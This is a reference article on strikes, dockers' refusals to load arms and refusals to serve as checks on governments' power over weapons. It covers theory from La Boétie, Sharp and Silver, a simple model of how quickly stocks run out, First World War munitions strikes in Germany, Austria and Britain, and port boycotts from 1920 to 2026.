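# Strikes and refusals as a check on power over weapons, and what automation does to them

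## Why rulers and owners depend on people who can stop work

Armed force depends on labour at every stage. Factory workers make weapons, dockers and railway workers move them, mechanics repair them, and soldiers, sailors and pilots fire them. Any of these groups can stop work. A *stoppage* is a collective halt to work, whether people call it a strike, a walkout or a shutdown. *Selective refusal*, which British trade unions called "blacking", means staying at work but declining to handle one cargo, product or project. A *refusal to fire* is a soldier, sailor or pilot's refusal to use weapons, or to serve at all.

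Some of these refusals have limited what governments could do with their weapons, and others have achieved nothing. The outcome depends largely on how badly the government or company needs the people who stop work and how soon it can manage without them. That need shrinks as factories automate, and some writers argue that AI will end it.

### Power that rulers borrow

The idea that rulers live off the cooperation of the ruled is old. The French judge Étienne de La Boétie gave a classic statement of it in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (English translation 1942). His translator, Harry Kurz, dates the essay to 1548, when La Boétie was about eighteen, while Liberty Fund, in *Étienne de la Boétie, "The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude"*, dates it to around 1552 or 1553. It circulated in manuscript until the 1570s, when French Protestants printed it to stir up rebellion after the St Bartholomew's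 Day massacre.

La Boétie observes that a tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body, like anybody else, so he relies on some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie tells them. They don't need to attack the tyrant, because he will fall if they stop supplying him.

La Boétie also explained why people so rarely stop obeying. Those born under a tyrant think obedience is natural, and many of them profit from it. Five or six favourites have the tyrant's ear, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more hold offices under the six hundred, until millions are tied to the tyrant in this way. This fits awkwardly with the essay's earlier claim that people need only wish for freedom to have it. For an arms worker, these ties matter more than the tyrant's dependence on obedience, because the worker's wage comes from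 the same state or company whose orders the worker would have to refuse.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, gave the idea a more systematic form. He named six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command;
- human resources, the number of people who obey and help;
- the skills and knowledge of those people;
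- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared faith;
- material resources, including money, transport and communications;
- sanctions, the punishments a ruler can inflict.

Sharp set out this list in a 1973 book, as Brian Martin notes in his review essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*. Every item on it comes from other people, even sanctions, because a ruler punishes through police and soldiers, who may become lax or mutiny.

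Sharp is more careful than La Boétie about what refusal requires. It has to be widespread and continue after the punishments start. It also needs organisation, because a ruler can deal with people one at a time if they have no independent bodies, such as occupational groups, churches or town governments. But Sharp goes too far when he dismisses the theory that the side with the greater capacity for violence wins. He concedes that part of the population often stays loyal and will punish those who refuse, and a loyal minority with guns has sometimes been enough to win.

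He writes that how far refusal thwarts a ruler depends on how many people and institutions refuse and how much the ruler depends on them. A few hundred people who alone know how to make a fuse can therefore matter more than ten thousand clerks whose work can wait.

### Position and organisation

In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguished two kinds of worker power. *Associational power* comes from forming collective organisations, above all unions and parties, but also works councils and, in some circumstances, community groups. *Structural power* "results simply from the location of workers within the economic system", so workers can have it without belonging to any organisation.

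Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) further divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have *marketplace bargaining power* when employers would struggle to replace them because their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live for a while on something other than wages. They have *workplace bargaining power* when they work in a tightly linked process, where a halt at one point spreads well beyond it. The extreme case is a *bottleneck*, a point that production or supply must pass through and that few people can operate.

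One of these two forms of structural power can grow while the other shrinks. According to Silver, the assembly line needed less skill than craft production and let employers hire people with no industrial experience, which weakened workers in the labour market. But it also let a small group in one section halt a whole plant. Automation could repeat the pattern, leaving a smaller workforce that is easier to replace but can do more damage by stopping work.

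Silver argues that workers gained bargaining power against their own states from the late nineteenth century, as rivalry between empires made them indispensable "cogs in the war machines", in the factories and at the front. States expanded workers' rights to keep them loyal.

Some workers have bargaining power because of their position in production rather than their skill. Kim Moody (2023), in *In Search of Worker Strategy*, traces this idea to the economist John Dunlop, who saw the force of unofficial strikes while working for the US National War Labor Board during the Second World War. Dunlop wrote in 1949 that strategic workers owe their bargaining power to their "location and position in the productive process". The historian John Womack gives the example of janitors in a high-rise office block. Employers regard them as unskilled, but the building soon becomes impossible to work in without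 them.

In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike*, the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone (1983) tried to measure each industry's position in the economy using input-output tables, in which national statisticians record how much each industry buys from every other. The row for electricity, for instance, shows how much power each industry buys. Those industries also supply others, so a researcher can use the table to trace how the effects of a halt at the power stations would spread. An industry whose output feeds many others scores high on what Perrone called disruptive potential.

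The results surprised him. Moody reports that disruptive potential had some effect on wages but little on how readily workers struck. Moody suggests that employers may have raised pay when workers only threatened to strike, in which case a count of strikes would understate structural power. The finding also fits a simpler explanation, that the ability to cause disruption is not enough to make workers strike.

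Perrone's measure has two weaknesses when applied to weapons. Input-output tables measure money, but the lack of a cheap part can ground an expensive weapon. They also treat each industry as a single unit, which hides the few workers at a bottleneck. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a conference paper of August 2026, addresses the second weakness by joining US input-output tables to data on which occupations each industry employs. It scores occupations on how far a disruption would travel downstream from them, how central they are in the network, and how much they connect parts of it that would otherwise have no link.

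Railways are a good civilian example of structural power. In October 2022, when a national strike of US rail workers looked possible, the Perryman Group, a consultancy, reviewed how much several hundred industrial sectors use rail freight. Its report, *The Economic Impact of a National Rail Strike* (2022), estimated that a month without trains would cost over $285 billion in gross product. The figure is a projection for a hypothetical shutdown, and it matters less than how the losses would spread to other industries. Chemical plants, refineries and food producers would have been among the worst hit, although none of their own staff would have walked out.

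Teachers have much less of this kind of leverage, because missed lessons don't directly halt production in other industries. Their strikes depend on numbers, organisation and the sympathy of parents, which makes them an example of associational power. In *When Do Mass Labor Strikes Reshape the Public?*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez describes research which found that parents exposed to the widespread US teachers' strikes of 2018 became more supportive of the teachers and of the labour movement. But teachers' strikes also put some pressure on other employers, because school closures keep some parents home from work.

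Writers on labour disagree about which kind of power comes first. Womack argues that organisers should look for the technically strategic positions. Catalyst's *How Can Workers Organize Against Capital Today?* (2023) names four respondents who object to that priority, among them Katy Fox-Hodess, who has studied dockworkers in Latin America. She points out that dockers everywhere work at a bottleneck, but in countries where unions are generally weak, port unions tend to be weak too, and their members often cannot use their position at all. The labour historian Nelson Lichtenstein warns that unofficial strikes at General Motors after 1937 helped the well-placed workers who called them, but could turn other workers against the strikers when a strike in one department caused layoffs in the next. Fox-Hodess has the stronger case, because although position limits what a stoppage can hold up, without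 organisation the stoppage may never start or may end within days.

### Four questions to put to a stoppage

When work on weapons stops, what happens next depends mostly on which work has stopped, how long stocks will last, who or what can replace the strikers, and what the state can do to them.

The size of a walkout is often a poor guide to how much production it stops. A strike may close a whole factory while three others keep making the same product. But a dozen inspectors may hold up every shell by staying home, because no shell can leave without their signature.

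*Stock* means goods in store, measured in days of normal use. There is practically no stock of ready-mixed concrete. Gabriel Winant (2024), in his review of *Labor Power and Strategy*, describes the US Supreme Court case *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters*, in which drivers walked out and left wet concrete in some of their trucks. The concrete hardened and became worthless, and the company saved the trucks only by acting quickly. Ammunition, by contrast, keeps for years, so a government that expects a strike can stockpile it in advance.

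*Substitution* means replacing the people who stop work, whether by using other workers, soldiers, another supplier, another route or a machine. How far machines can do this is disputed even in civilian warehouses. The researcher Nantina Vgontzas has argued that Amazon's AI-driven technology basically cancels the positional power of its workers. Moody disagrees, arguing that goods still pass through human hands between conveyor belts, robots and vans, and that people can stop the flow at each handover.

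A government can respond to a strike with a *back-to-work order*, which legally obliges strikers to resume work on pain of a fine, dismissal, prison or conscription. Fox-Hodess expects governments to intervene more often the more strategic the industry is, and Moody's American examples fit this. President George W. Bush invoked the Taft-Hartley Act against the west-coast dockers in 2002, and the Biden administration blocked a strike by railway workers. The state can also act through the courts. In the Glacier Northwest case, the union argued that the dispute belonged with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal labour agency, but the Supreme Court let the company's suit over the ruined concrete go ahead, without deciding whether the union had to pay. Reddy notes in *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike* that US law gives strikes much narrower protection than political speech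 and favours "economic" strikes over "political" ones. A walkout over pay at a missile plant therefore has stronger legal protection than a walkout over where the missiles are sent.

### How long until the shortage

Stocks and substitution combine into a simple calculation. It is this reference's own, and none of the authors above is responsible for it. Suppose that the target of a stoppage goes on using goods at the normal rate, and that a share *r* of normal supply still arrives, from substitutes or from workers who stayed in. Each day the store then shrinks by 1 − *r* of a day's use. If the store held *S* days of normal use at the start,

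days until shortage = *S* / (1 − *r*).

The table takes a stock of 60 days and sets it against strikers who can hold out for 90.

| Share of supply that continues (*r*) | Days until shortage | Strikers who can last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | outlast the stock by 30 days |
| 0.4 | 100 | give out 10 days too early |
| 0.9 | 600 | give out 510 days too early |
| 1 | never | cannot cause a shortage |

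The break-even point is *r* = 1 − 60/90, or one third, so these strikers have to cut off more than two thirds of supply to outlast the store. Each increase in substitution also adds more time than the one before. Going from no replacement supply to a tenth adds less than a week, while going from eight tenths to nine tenths adds 300 days. A government that has already replaced most of a striking workforce therefore has good reason to spend heavily on replacing the rest. The strikers have just as good a reason to look for the one component that nobody else makes, because *r* may still be zero for that component.

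Use rarely stays at its peacetime rate in a war. If it rises to *u* times that rate, the formula becomes *S* / (*u* − *r*). With *u* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.4, the 60-day stock runs out after about 55 days instead of 100, and the strikers who would have lost in peacetime now win because they can hold out a month longer than the stock. Rationing that cuts use to *u* = 0.7 makes the same stock last 200 days.

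The formula leaves out repression, public opinion and the spread of strikes. It takes the strikers' 90 days as given, but arresting the organisers or drafting the strikers into the army can cut that to nine. Sharp would answer that punishment works only on people who fear it enough to go back, which is true, but many do go back. Donations and sympathetic neighbours lengthen a strike, and an embarrassed government may settle while its depots are still full. A hostile public can force the strikers to give up just as early. If railway workers join the strike by refusing to carry the replacement supplies, *r* falls from week to week, and a strike that looked hopeless at first may become winnable.

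This power doesn't favour any particular cause, and owners can stop work as well as workers can. In the mid-1990s, employees at the Staley plant in Decatur, Illinois, put pressure on the company from inside the plant, using a method that the union organiser Jerry Tucker had devised and called "running the plant backwards". Staley responded by locking them out. Elected governments are as exposed to refusals as dictators are, because they depend on the same six sources of power. Soldiers who ignore an elected cabinet's lawful order withdraw the same cooperation as soldiers who refuse to shoot for a tyrant, and dockers who hold back arms that a parliament has voted to send are overruling that parliament.

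## Munitions workers' strikes in the First World War

In November 1914, three months into the war, the German army had enough artillery shells left for six days. Welskopp (2015), in *Labor (Germany)*, attributes the shortage to planning for a short war and to the British blockade, which cut off the raw materials for explosives. No strike was involved, but with a stock that small, a complete halt in shell production could have stopped the guns from firing within a week.

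### Why shells gave metalworkers leverage

The armies fired shells faster than peacetime industry could make them, so governments ordered all that firms could deliver. Making shells required turners, who cut metal to size on a lathe, and toolmakers, who made and adjusted the cutting tools. Less skilled workers could run a lathe that a skilled man had set up, but few could set it up themselves.

Skilled men were scarce partly because the armies had taken them. In Britain, 20 per cent of engineers (the British term for skilled metalworkers) and 24 per cent of chemical and explosives workers had enlisted by July 1915, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Labour, Labour Movements, Trade Unions and Strikes (Great Britain and Ireland)*. Germany kept more of its industrial workers at home, but it also ran short. In autumn 1916 the army demanded huge increases in guns and ammunition under its Hindenburg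 Programme, and construction of new factories began before anyone had found qualified workers for them.

Firms bid against each other for the same men. Welskopp writes that a highly skilled toolsetter in a Berlin gun factory might earn 25 marks a day, while a worker in a small-town weaving mill earned 3.5. The army paid generous prices, so an employer with a full order book usually lost less by raising wages than by letting his machines stand idle.

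The turners therefore had both of Silver's kinds of structural power. They were hard to replace, and the rest of the factory could not work for long without them. In Berlin they also used this position to win concessions for weaker groups, especially women, as the historian Ralf Hoffrogge describes in *Räteaktivisten in der USPD*.

Employers had some substitutes. The number of women in German industry rose from 1.4 million in 1913 to 2.1 million in 1918, and firms also used prisoners of war and forced labourers from occupied territory. These workers took over much of the repetitive work but did not end the shortage of skilled men.

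### Richard Müller's shop stewards

The German trade unions announced in 1914 that they would not strike during the war, so anyone who wanted a strike had to organise it without the union leaders. Richard Müller, who headed the turners' branch of the metalworkers' union in Berlin, was an unlikely person to do this, because he had published a pamphlet in 1913 that recommended using six carefully matched paper forms to keep union members active.

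Müller and his friends sought out opponents of the war at "turners' festivals" and over beer after official union meetings, but soon began meeting in secret instead. The network that grew out of these secret meetings, later called the Revolutionary Shop Stewards, had only 50 to 80 members, but each represented a whole factory and had trusted contacts in its departments and workshops. The stewards could reach thousands of metalworkers through these contacts, and workers in unorganised factories often struck in sympathy. Hoffrogge writes that by 1918 the stewards could halt the entire Berlin arms industry.

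The group was so small and informal that the police found it hard to break up. The stewards published no leaflets of their own and called a strike only when they thought the workers were ready for one. They made fun of the Spartacus group, the revolutionary socialists around Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg, for wanting constant demonstrations, which they called "revolutionary gymnastics". The stewards' example supports Fox-Hodess's point that position is of little use without organisation. Turners had been scarce since the start of the war, but they could not have stopped arms production across a whole city without a network linking its factories.

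### From 55,000 strikers to 200,000

The first of the three mass strikes began on 28 June 1916, the day Liebknecht went on trial for treason over his opposition to the war. About 55,000 munitions workers left their factories and marched through Berlin. In Brunswick, an estimated 60 per cent of the workforce in about 65 factories joined the strike. The organisers had less than 24 hours' notice (Johns and Carlyle 2018, *Richard Muller and the Revolutionary Shop Stewards*).

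Hunger made the next strikes larger. The potato harvest had failed, and many Germans lived on turnips through the winter of 1916–17. In February 1917 the Berlin police reported on two strikes at the Schwartzkopff works, which made torpedoes. On 3 February some 2,900 workers walked out over food, and output fell to three torpedoes a day. A week later 700 toolmakers and lathe operators struck for higher pay, and production stopped altogether. The smaller strike did more damage because the toolmakers and lathe operators were harder to do without. Udry's *The Advance Skirmishes of the German Revolution (1917-1918) and Richard Müller* includes a translation of the police report. The officer who wrote the report wanted the army to call up the ringleaders, so he had a reason to make the damage sound serious.

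The government then announced that it would cut the bread ration by a quarter from 16 April. Müller planned to have the Berlin metalworkers' assembly vote on 15 April for a strike with political demands, but the authorities arrested him two days earlier and took him to a military base. The strike went ahead under Adolf Cohen, the head of the union in Berlin, who had not wanted it and steered it towards demands for food. The union registered over 200,000 strikers at 300 firms. In his own history, Müller thought that 300,000 would be no exaggeration, since many strikers never registered.

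Government officials promised the strikers' negotiators more meat, bread and potatoes within weeks. The army offered to review Müller's call-up and said it would not draft anyone as punishment for striking if the strike ended immediately. The factory delegates voted narrowly to return to work. Müller blamed Cohen for this. He was Cohen's rival, and his arrest had kept him away, but the narrow vote suggests that many delegates shared his view.

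About 50,000 workers, including those at the German Arms and Munitions Factory, stayed out for a few more days. They supported the Leipzig strikers' demands for affordable food and coal, equal suffrage, an end to censorship and compulsory labour, the release of political prisoners, and a peace in which Germany would keep none of the land it had conquered. The army responded by placing the factory under military control.

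### January 1918 in Austria-Hungary and Germany

The next wave started in Austria on 14 January 1918, when the government halved the flour ration and workers at the Daimler factory in Wiener Neustadt, south of Vienna, immediately walked out. By midday the town's other arms factories had joined them, and within days the strike had spread to Vienna, Hungary and Poland. At the peak, on 20 January, up to 750,000 people were reportedly on strike, according to *The 'January strike' as the biggest strike movement in Austrian history*.

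The strikers' main demand was immediate peace with Russia, whose new Bolshevik government was then negotiating at Brest-Litovsk. Emperor Karl, alarmed, telegraphed his foreign minister, Count Czernin, urging a quick agreement because "if there is no peace there will be a revolution here". Czernin publicly promised a peace without conquests, better food supplies and reform of the wartime labour laws. The Social Democratic leadership then called for an end to the strike, the workers' council agreed after a heated debate, and the strike began to break up on 21 January. The authorities hastened its end by arresting many activists, and the government did not keep its promises.

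News of the strike in Vienna reached Berlin before it was clear how little the Austrians had won. A Spartacus leaflet of 25 January, translated in *The Strikes of January 1918* (German History in Documents and Images), listed Czernin's promises as concessions already made and called on German workers to finish what the Austrians had begun. It set Monday 28 January as the start of the strike and called on factories to elect one delegate for every thousand workers.

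The shop stewards started the strike. They had asked the deputies of the USPD, the anti-war socialist party that had split from the Social Democrats in 1917, to back a call for a revolutionary strike. Hoffrogge writes that the deputies feared arrest or a ban on their party and agreed only to a vaguer appeal that did not mention a strike.

On the first day 414 elected delegates met and adopted Müller's programme. It called for peace without annexations or indemnities, with workers' representatives at the negotiations. It also demanded better food, the release of political prisoners, universal suffrage, and an end to the state of siege and to military control of factories. The delegates chose an action committee of eleven and invited the USPD and the Social Democrats to send representatives to it.

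Estimates of the number of strikers in Berlin range from about 400,000 to 500,000. Both Welskopp and Weinhauer (2017), in *Labour Movements and Strikes, Social Conflict and Control, Protest and Repression (Germany)*, put the national total at about a million. A cable in the New Zealand Herald's *Strike Involving 100,000 Workers at Berlin* (1918) reported that the strike had also reached the torpedo factory at Kiel, and that the navy secretary had gone to Wilhelmshaven to warn dockyard workers that stopping work would be treason. The strike in Munich was slower and smaller, with around 8,000 people taking part by 1 February.

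The government refused to bargain. It banned strike meetings, declared the action committee illegal and threatened its members with prosecution. The army tightened the state of siege, set up courts martial and, on 1 February, threatened to impose martial law. The action committee gave in and called for a return to work on 3 February. Soldiers and police arrested the leaders, and the army conscripted up to 50,000 strikers.

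### The army call-up as a punishment

Conscription let the German state threaten strikers with military service, a threat that few peacetime employers can make. Many metalworkers were at home only because their firms had claimed them as irreplaceable, and the army could withdraw that protection from anyone who struck. It could call up an organiser without a trial, which took him away from his workmates, cut his pay and put his life at risk.

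Munitions workers sent to the front could no longer make shells. The army could draft the organisers, and perhaps one striker in twenty after January 1918, but drafting the whole workforce would have caused the shortage it wanted to prevent. This may be why the generals preferred to use the draft as a bargaining threat in April 1917, when they offered to spare strikers who returned to work immediately.

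The evidence on whether drafting worked is mixed. The Berlin police report of February 1917 claimed the arrests and call-ups after the protests for Liebknecht had hit the workers like an electric shock and brought a period of calm, after which the agitation revived. Hoffrogge concludes that mass arrests and call-ups after every strike failed to stop the movement from growing, and the numbers support this up to January 1918. After that, the repression seems to have worked for longer. Münchner Stadtmuseum's *The January strike of 1918* finds only a handful of isolated political strikes in Bavaria until the autumn. In Berlin the shop stewards were without Müller, who was in the army until September. But repression was probably not the only cause of the lull. Weinhauer says the German offensives of spring 1918 pushed the anti-war mood aside for some months, presumably because victory seemed possible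 again.

Drafting workers could also move discontent from the factories into the armed forces. The German navy had called up many young industrial workers for their mechanical training, and its sailors, rather than the Berlin shop stewards, set off the revolution of November 1918.

### Certificates and dilution in Britain

Britain relied more on law and negotiation. The Munitions of War Act, passed on 2 July 1915, made strikes and lockouts in munitions work illegal and sent disputes to compulsory arbitration. Thomas Fyfe, a Glasgow judge who chaired munitions tribunals, explained the system in *Employers and Workmen under the Munitions of War Acts* (1917). In factories under government control, the Act suspended any custom that restricted output, and the state took part of the employers' excess profits. "Munitions work" came to include the repair of railway wagons and the manufacture of fire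 bricks.

The government could also extend the ban to other industries by royal proclamation. It did so for the South Wales coalfield on 13 July 1915, but some 200,000 miners struck two days later anyway. Ministers could not imprison that many men and still have coal for the navy, so within a week they conceded most of what the miners wanted. Strikes went on throughout the war despite the ban, according to UK Parliament's *Munitions of War Act 1915*.

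Section 7 of the Act was harder to defy. If a munitions worker left his job without a *leaving certificate* from his employer or a tribunal, no other employer could hire him for six weeks. The skilled man lost much of his marketplace bargaining power, since he could no longer use a rival firm's offer to get a rise. His employer, however, was not obliged to keep him.

The other grievance was *dilution*, which meant dividing up skilled work so that less skilled workers, many of them women, could do parts of it. The number of women in munitions rose from 212,000 in July 1914 to 945,000 in November 1918. Dilution replaced skilled men before a strike rather than during one, so employers who learned to manage with fewer skilled men would find it easier to hold out in a later strike. The unions accepted dilution only on the government's promise that the old rules would return after the war, and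 an employer who broke that promise faced a fine of up to £50.

Both grievances caused early trouble on the Clyde, the river with Glasgow's shipyards and engineering works. On 4 January 1916 an MP told the House of Commons that section 7 had put munitions workers "in a position of slavery" (Hansard). He cited Lord Balfour of Burleigh's official report on the Clyde unrest, which discussed leaving certificates more than once. That spring, during strikes connected with dilution, the government removed leading shop stewards from Glasgow under the Defence of the Realm Act, its wartime emergency law, and the strikes soon collapsed.

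### The engineers' strike of May 1917

In March 1917 the MP Will Thorne asked the government to shorten or abolish the six-week rule, but the minister's spokesman refused (Hansard, 15 March 1917). In April the government introduced a bill to allow dilution on private work, such as textile machinery and farm implements. This alarmed engineers because the case for dilution had rested on the needs of the war. If it spread to ordinary commercial work, they had less reason to believe they would get their old position back.

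The strike started in Rochdale, at the textile machinery firm Tweedale & Smalley, where management had sacked employees for resisting dilution on private work. Others came out in sympathy, and about 200,000 engineers eventually joined. Many were also angry that the government was replacing the "trade card" scheme, which had protected skilled engineers from military service. *Britain's biggest wartime stoppage*, which draws on official files and the engineers' union records, argues that both issues would have been easier to settle without war weariness and falling real earnings. As in Berlin, the strike was unofficial and local shop stewards spread it.

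The British government arrested seven members of the strike committee and charged them with impeding the supply of munitions. The union's executive council told delegates to go home and get their members back to work, after which official leaders would negotiate. The *Colonist*, a New Zealand newspaper, reported both steps on 21 May 1917. Arrests and union pressure had also ended the April strike in Berlin, but the British government conceded more.

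By August the new minister of munitions, Winston Churchill, had dropped dilution on private work. The Munitions of War Act 1917, which became law on 21 August, let him repeal section 7, and leaving certificates ended on 15 October. Employers still needed the minister's consent to hire a munitions worker for other work, and faced fines of up to £5 for each day they broke the rule.

Ministers had feared that skilled men would rush from firm to firm. In November the ministry's spokesman told the Commons that there had been "no general dislocation of work", although some men, particularly in the toolrooms, had moved and some workers were using their freedom to ask for higher wages. He credited a bonus of just over 12 per cent for munitions workers on time rates with keeping others in their jobs. He also conceded that the certificates had been an "undoubted cause of discontent" (Hansard, 26 November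 1917). Eight months after refusing to give them up, the government had found that it could do without them if it raised pay. The order of events suggests that the May strike contributed to this change, though it was not the only pressure on ministers.

### Pay and food, but not peace

Despite their leverage, German metalworkers lost real income during the war. Average nominal earnings for men in industry doubled by September 1918, but prices rose faster. Men in the arms industries lost almost 23 per cent of their real yearly income between 1914 and 1918, while workers in "peacetime" industries such as textiles lost 44 per cent. Being hard to replace seems to have roughly halved the loss. It is hard to say how much of that difference came from strikes, since firms competing for skilled men would have raised wages anyway.

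The promises of food made in April 1917 produced little. Supplies were lowest that summer, when most German consumers had to survive on about 1,000 calories a day. Some workers did better by dealing directly with factory managers, who could find food for their workforce when the authorities could not.

German workers won their most durable gain through parliament, with the Auxiliary Service Law of December 1916. The law obliged men between 17 and 60 to work in war-related jobs. To get it through the Reichstag, the army had to accept arbitration boards with equal numbers of employers and union delegates, and workers' committees in every industrial establishment with 50 or more employees. The two largest strikes came later, so they cannot have caused the law. The concessions fit Silver's argument that states at war expand workers' rights because they need the workers.

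The strikers won almost nothing on war policy while the war lasted. Emperor Karl's telegram shows that a strike could frighten a head of state into wanting peace sooner. But the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, signed on 3 March 1918, a month after the Berlin strike, stripped Russia of vast territories, the opposite of what both sets of strikers had demanded. Germany got a government answerable to parliament in October 1918, once its generals knew they had lost the war.

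Most British engineers had made demands that the government could meet while continuing the war, and meeting them got the guns made. The German strikers of January 1918 asked their rulers to give up the war aims that the guns were meant to serve. A week's stoppage was far too short to force that on military leaders who still expected to win.

### How much production the strikes cost

Figures for lost weapons production are much rarer than figures for the number of strikers. According to The National Archives' *Strike action*, a March 1917 strike over pay at the Vickers works in Barrow, in north-west England, delayed guns by two to three weeks. The stoppage at Schwartzkopff held up torpedoes. Both works depended on a few skilled workers, who could delay a finished weapon by stopping work.

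The January strike was far larger, but it was spread thinly over German industry and lasted only about a week. German industry employed some 6.8 million people in 1918, so a million strikers were about 15 per cent of its workforce. If all the strikers had stayed out for a full week, industry would have lost at most roughly 0.3 per cent of a year's work. The share lost was higher in munitions, where most strikers worked, though later overtime could make up some of the loss.

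Shortages of transport and coal did more harm than the strikes. The Hindenburg Programme's building boom caused a transport crisis that left factories short of coal, and firms did not reach their spring 1917 output targets until that autumn. Welskopp also describes exhausted, underfed workers who spent whole night shifts cursing and dozing while the foreman was away. This slow loss of effort probably harmed the army more than the strikes did, and the army could not end it by arresting strike leaders.

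### The "stab in the back"

After the war, German nationalists claimed that the army had never lost in the field and that traitors at home, above all socialists and Jews, had stabbed it in the back. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who had commanded the army, endorsed the claim before a parliamentary inquiry in November 1919. Nationalists cited the January 1918 strike as a main piece of evidence because it had interrupted munitions work seven weeks before Germany's major offensive in the west.

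The claim was later used against Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democratic leader who became the republic's first president. He had joined the strike's action committee and said afterwards that he did so to end the strike. In 1924 a court in Magdeburg nevertheless held that he had committed treason in the legal sense.

Historians reject the claim chiefly because of the order of events. The strike was over by early February, and the German artillery still had enough shells to fire more than a million in about five hours when the offensive opened on 21 March. The offensives failed over the following months, and the Allies then drove the German army back. *The Promise of A Revolution*, a review of Hoffrogge's book on Müller in the Marxists Internet Archive, points out that Generals Ludendorff and Hindenburg themselves concluded in late September that the war was lost.

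In a more careful version of the argument, the soldiers were on a concealed strike by the summer of 1918. Weinhauer finds no far-reaching strike of that kind and no widespread collapse of military order, although discipline and the will to fight were weakening, and influenza made matters worse. The fleet mutinied about a month after the generals had given up on victory.

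## Dockers who refuse to load weapons, 1920 to 2026

In May 1920, Poland was at war with Soviet Russia, and its army had just taken Kiev. On 10 May, dockers in London refused to load munitions for Poland onto a freighter called the *Jolly George*, and the men who supplied ships with coal refused to fuel it. Their union supported them. Within days the shipping company had put the munitions back on the quay, and the *Jolly George* sailed without them.

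The refusal was selective, so the dockers could keep loading other ships and earning their wages. It made no visible difference to the war, in which France was Poland's main supplier. It did affect British politics, because it gave union leaders reason to think their members would act.

British unions made a much larger threat in August 1920. The Red Army had driven the Poles back almost to Warsaw, and the British government warned Moscow that it might intervene. The Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress set up a Council of Action and threatened a general strike if Britain went to war. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, said that he wanted peace, and Britain sent no troops. Labour claimed the credit, but Lloyd George had shown little appetite for fighting Russia before the threat, the public was tired of war, and a Polish victory outside Warsaw in the middle of the month removed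 the reason to intervene. The threat probably helped him overrule more warlike colleagues such as Churchill, but it is hard to credit it with more than that.

A similar refusal by American longshoremen achieved less. In December 1938, Chinese Americans in San Francisco picketed a ship loading scrap iron for Japan, which had invaded China, and the longshoremen refused to cross the picket line. The protest ended within days, after the union promised to campaign for an embargo. Scrap shipments to Japan continued until the US government stopped them in autumn 1940.

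### The *Bahri Yanbu* in Genoa, 2019

Genoa's dockers have refused military cargo since at least the Vietnam War. New Left Review's *In Genoa* recounts that they blocked ships supplying American troops in Indochina and others supplying Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile, and that workers at a Scottish factory refused to repair the dictatorship's jet engines.

In 2019 dockers at Le Havre, in northern France, refused to load French-made howitzers onto the *Bahri Yanbu*, a Saudi cargo ship. The ship's next reported stop was Genoa, and French activists feared that the guns would be sent there by road. They warned Italian disarmament campaigners, who gained the support of the Autonomous Port Workers' Collective (CALP), a group of Genoa dockers.

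The howitzers never reached Genoa, but the *Bahri Yanbu* was also due to collect electric generators there, made by the Italian company Teknel. Their papers described them as civilian goods, but checks turned up an authorisation to export arms. The likely customer was the Saudi National Guard, which was fighting in Yemen. The dockers refused to load the generators, citing a 1990 Italian law that prohibits supplying weapons to countries at war. Teknel gave up on the shipment, and the ship left without it.

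The law helped the dockers because they could present their refusal as obedience to a rule that the government was neglecting. An employer who wanted to punish them would have had to argue in public, with the documents disclosed, that the cargo was lawful. But the law did not keep the generators in Italy, and they later went to Saudi Arabia through Venice, where nobody stopped them.

The Genoa refusal only delayed deliveries to the Saudi forces, but it did more for the dockers' organisation. According to New Left Review, it prompted them to build up their contacts with dockers elsewhere in Europe, so that a union in one port could warn the next about a ship.

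### Ammunition, arms parts and steel

The dockers used those contacts far more after October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and Israel went to war in Gaza. Most accounts of these refusals come from unions and their supporters, who have reason to emphasise their successes. Truthout's *European Dockworkers Are Refusing to Load Weapons for Israel's Genocide in Gaza* (2025), for example, is by organisers who campaign for such refusals.

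In October 2024 dockers at Piraeus, the port of Athens, stopped a cargo of ammunition bound for Israel. Priante Martin, in *Arrest warrant issued after Greek dockworkers block Israel-bound ammunition cargo*, reported that an arrest warrant followed and that the Chinese shipping group Cosco controls the docks. Unions told reporters that Piraeus workers blocked arms shipments four times between 2024 and 2026, according to Internazionale's *Sciopero dei portuali il 30 ottobre in più di cento porti* (2026). If that count is right, the warrant did not deter the dockers for long. The unions also claimed that dockers in Tangier had delayed hundreds of tonnes of arms for Israel by at least two months in 2024.

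Swedish dockers tried a longer action in 2025, a six-day boycott of all military cargo to and from Israel. In their union's ballot, 68 per cent of members voted for it. The labour court upheld the boycott in a preliminary ruling. On the same day, the Gothenburg RoRo Terminal dismissed the union's deputy chair, Erik Helgeson. Truthout calls the dismissal retaliation, and the union took the company to court over it.

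On 4 June 2025 dockers at Fos-sur-Mer, the main cargo port of Marseille, refused to load arms components for Israel, and the ship left without them. Genoa's dockers promised to inspect the ship when it arrived and block it if they found weapons.

In July the Piraeus dockers turned away a container ship, the *Cosco Shipping Pisces*, which was carrying war material from Singapore to Israel. They alerted dockers in Genoa, who stopped it from docking there too. Unlike in 2019, dockers at the next port on the route were ready for the ship. The cargo may still have reached Israel.

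The unions' strongest claim to a lasting result concerns a consignment of Indian steel in 2026. They say coordinated action kept three ships of the Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC) from entering port in Spain, unloading in Greece and entering Turkey. The steel ended up in Italy, where customs stopped it. The unions report 23 seized containers. Bocche Scucite's *Sciopero Internazionale dei portuali del 30 ottobre*, a translation of an article by the campaign group Progressive International, describes 17 containers of steel, originally bound for Israel, still stuck at Gioia Tauro in southern Italy that autumn. These containers may be part of the same cargo.

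At Gioia Tauro the unions and their allies had traced the containers and filed legal complaints as well as picketing. This seems to have mattered a good deal, because a shipping line can wait for a picket to end but cannot collect a container that customs officers refuse to release. The dockers' delay gave the Italian state time to act, and the state's decision extended the delay from days to months.

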